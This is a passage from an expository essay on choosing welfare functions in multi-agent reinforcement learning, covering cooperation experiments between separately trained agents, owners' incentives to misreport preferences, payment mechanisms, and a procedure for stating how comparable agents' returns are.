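For their experiments, Stastny and colleagues adapted an algorithm called approximate Markov tit-for-tat. Each agent learns a cooperative policy that maximises a given welfare function and a punishment policy to use if the other agent deviates. They also tested an algorithm in which each agent accounts for how its own learning affects the other's. They compared pairs of agents trained together with pairs trained separately. To avoid favouring one welfare function, they scored each pair by whichever welfare function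 in the experiment rated it highest.

Separately trained agents usually cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the coin game, where there is one obvious way to cooperate. In the concert game and a bargaining version of the coin game, separately trained agents with the same welfare function did slightly worse than agents trained together, and those with different welfare functions did much worse. In the bargaining coin game, some agents mistook behavior the other agent considered fair for defection and punished it.

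Stastny and colleagues then gave each agent a set of acceptable welfare functions. When an agent noticed that the other was following a different function, it picked again at random from its own set before considering punishment. In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two sets had nothing in common. But flexible agents are easy to exploit. An agent that accepts either the sum or an inequity-averse function will end up with the inequity-averse one if its partner accepts nothing else. Companies therefore have a reason to build agents that accept only one function, and two such agents may get nothing if their functions differ.

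These experiments assumed that each agent knew the other's rewards. Without that knowledge, an agent would find it harder to tell whether the other was selfish or just using a different welfare function. A mediator like the one Dodwadmath and Maghsudi propose would avoid the disagreement by applying one fairness measure to everyone, but the companies would first have to agree on the mediator and its measure.

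### Exaggerated reports

Most of these objectives assume that the designer knows the agents' true returns. This is reasonable when rewards come from events that anyone can observe, such as eating an apple. But if the agents' owners report their own preferences, each objective gives them a different incentive to misreport them.

Suppose agent 1's owner wants A, which gives the agent 10, rather than B, which gives it 4. Under the sum, the owner can get A chosen by tripling every number it reports. Under max-min, exaggerating doesn't help, but dividing every number by 4 does, because agent 1's reported return from B is then 1 and A has the larger minimum. Neither lie works under the Nash product with C as its baseline or under the sum of 0–1 values, because rescaling an agent's numbers doesn't change which option wins. But the owner can still misrepresent the gaps between options. If it reports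 a return of 1 from B and tells the truth about A and C, A wins by 20 to 10 under the Nash product and by 1.2 to 1.1 under the sum of 0–1 values.

Agents can also exploit the baseline. In the irrigation example, a farmer gains nothing by exaggerating the value of water, because $q_i$ cancels. But if the planner subtracted upfront costs, the farmer could invent a cost of 20 and get 50 units instead of 40. Shilov and colleagues leave these costs out partly because a planner would struggle to verify them.

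No choice of welfare function solves the problem completely. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved a result about rules that don't use chance, let agents have any preferences, and can select at least three different outcomes. Under any such rule, either one agent always gets its way or some agent can sometimes gain by lying about its preferences.

When utility is transferable, payments can remove the incentive to lie. Suppose the returns in the table are values in coins. The designer picks the option with the largest reported sum and charges each agent the value the other loses because of its presence. If both agents report truthfully, the designer picks B, and agent 1 pays nothing and gets a value of 4. If agent 1 triples its numbers, the designer picks A and agent 2 loses a value of 8. Agent 1 then pays 8 coins and is left with $10 - 8 = 2$, which is less than it gets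 by telling the truth. This solution works only for agents that have a common unit, because the designer has to add up amounts of money.

### Choosing the level of comparability first

Shilov and colleagues propose a three-step procedure. The designer first decides how far the agents' costs or utilities are comparable, then uses the theorems about permitted welfare functions to select an objective that this level of comparability allows, and finally applies the objective using only calculations whose results don't depend on arbitrary units. The designer can also choose an objective first and then collect the information it requires, for example by building better cost models or a mechanism that discourages lying.

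The procedure makes designers state an assumption they usually leave implicit. Designers who maximise a sum of returns must explain why a unit of return for one agent is worth the same as a unit for another, and cannot justify the sum only by calling it the standard objective. The procedure also catches reporting errors such as meaningless percentage gains.

However, the first step, choosing a level of comparability, often determines most of the decision. In the example with long- and short-distance commuters, Shilov and colleagues give reasons for three different levels. The choice of a larger house suggests that delays are not comparable. Everyone has the same 24 hours in a day, which suggests full comparability. If we convert time to money and ignore differences in income, only the units are comparable. Without comparability, the Nash product with uncontrolled traffic as its baseline ignores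 the extra delay on the first part of the long trip, because that delay occurs with or without control. Both groups then have an equal claim to the fast road. A planner who already favoured one of these results could pick the level that produces it.

The level of comparability does not always determine the objective. Under full comparability, the designer must still choose how much weight to give inequality. Without comparability, the designer must choose a baseline and powers for the Nash product, and the first table of returns shows that either choice can decide between A and B. Range normalisation, like the Nash product, is unaffected by each agent's units. Shilov and colleagues exclude it by requiring that the ranking of two outcomes depend on at most one fixed reference outcome. This condition rules out using each agent's best and worst outcomes, but it has little to do with how comparable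 the agents are.

A designer who follows the three steps should also report the comparability level and any baseline next to the objective, because a reader who sees only that a system "maximises welfare" cannot check the reasoning.

### Reporting each agent's return

A researcher who only wants to evaluate a method can avoid most of these choices by publishing every agent's return. Reporting (10, 2) for A and (4, 10) for B requires no comparison between agents, and it still shows that both are better for everyone than C. Readers who accept an exchange rate between the agents' returns can compute the sums themselves. A has a larger sum than B only if a unit of agent 1's return is worth more than 4/3 units of agent 2's.

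Summary statistics can reintroduce the comparison unnoticed. For example, reporting the poorest agent's return requires comparable levels of return, because otherwise there is no way to identify the poorest agent. Mohamed and colleagues report this figure, and they also rank the agents in each training run by return before averaging across runs, because a different agent may end up cleaning each time. This makes sense when all agents get a reward of 1 for an apple. When agents have different reward functions, averaging by role, such as "the agent that pays for electricity", would be safer than averaging by rank.

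Separate returns don't determine which policy the designer should deploy, and a learning algorithm that trains all the agents towards one goal needs a single number to maximise. A designer could train several policies with different weights or baselines and show the affected people a table of what each of them would get under each policy. They could read the whole table if there were only two agents and a handful of policies, but with a hundred agents somebody would have to summarise it, which would require a welfare function.
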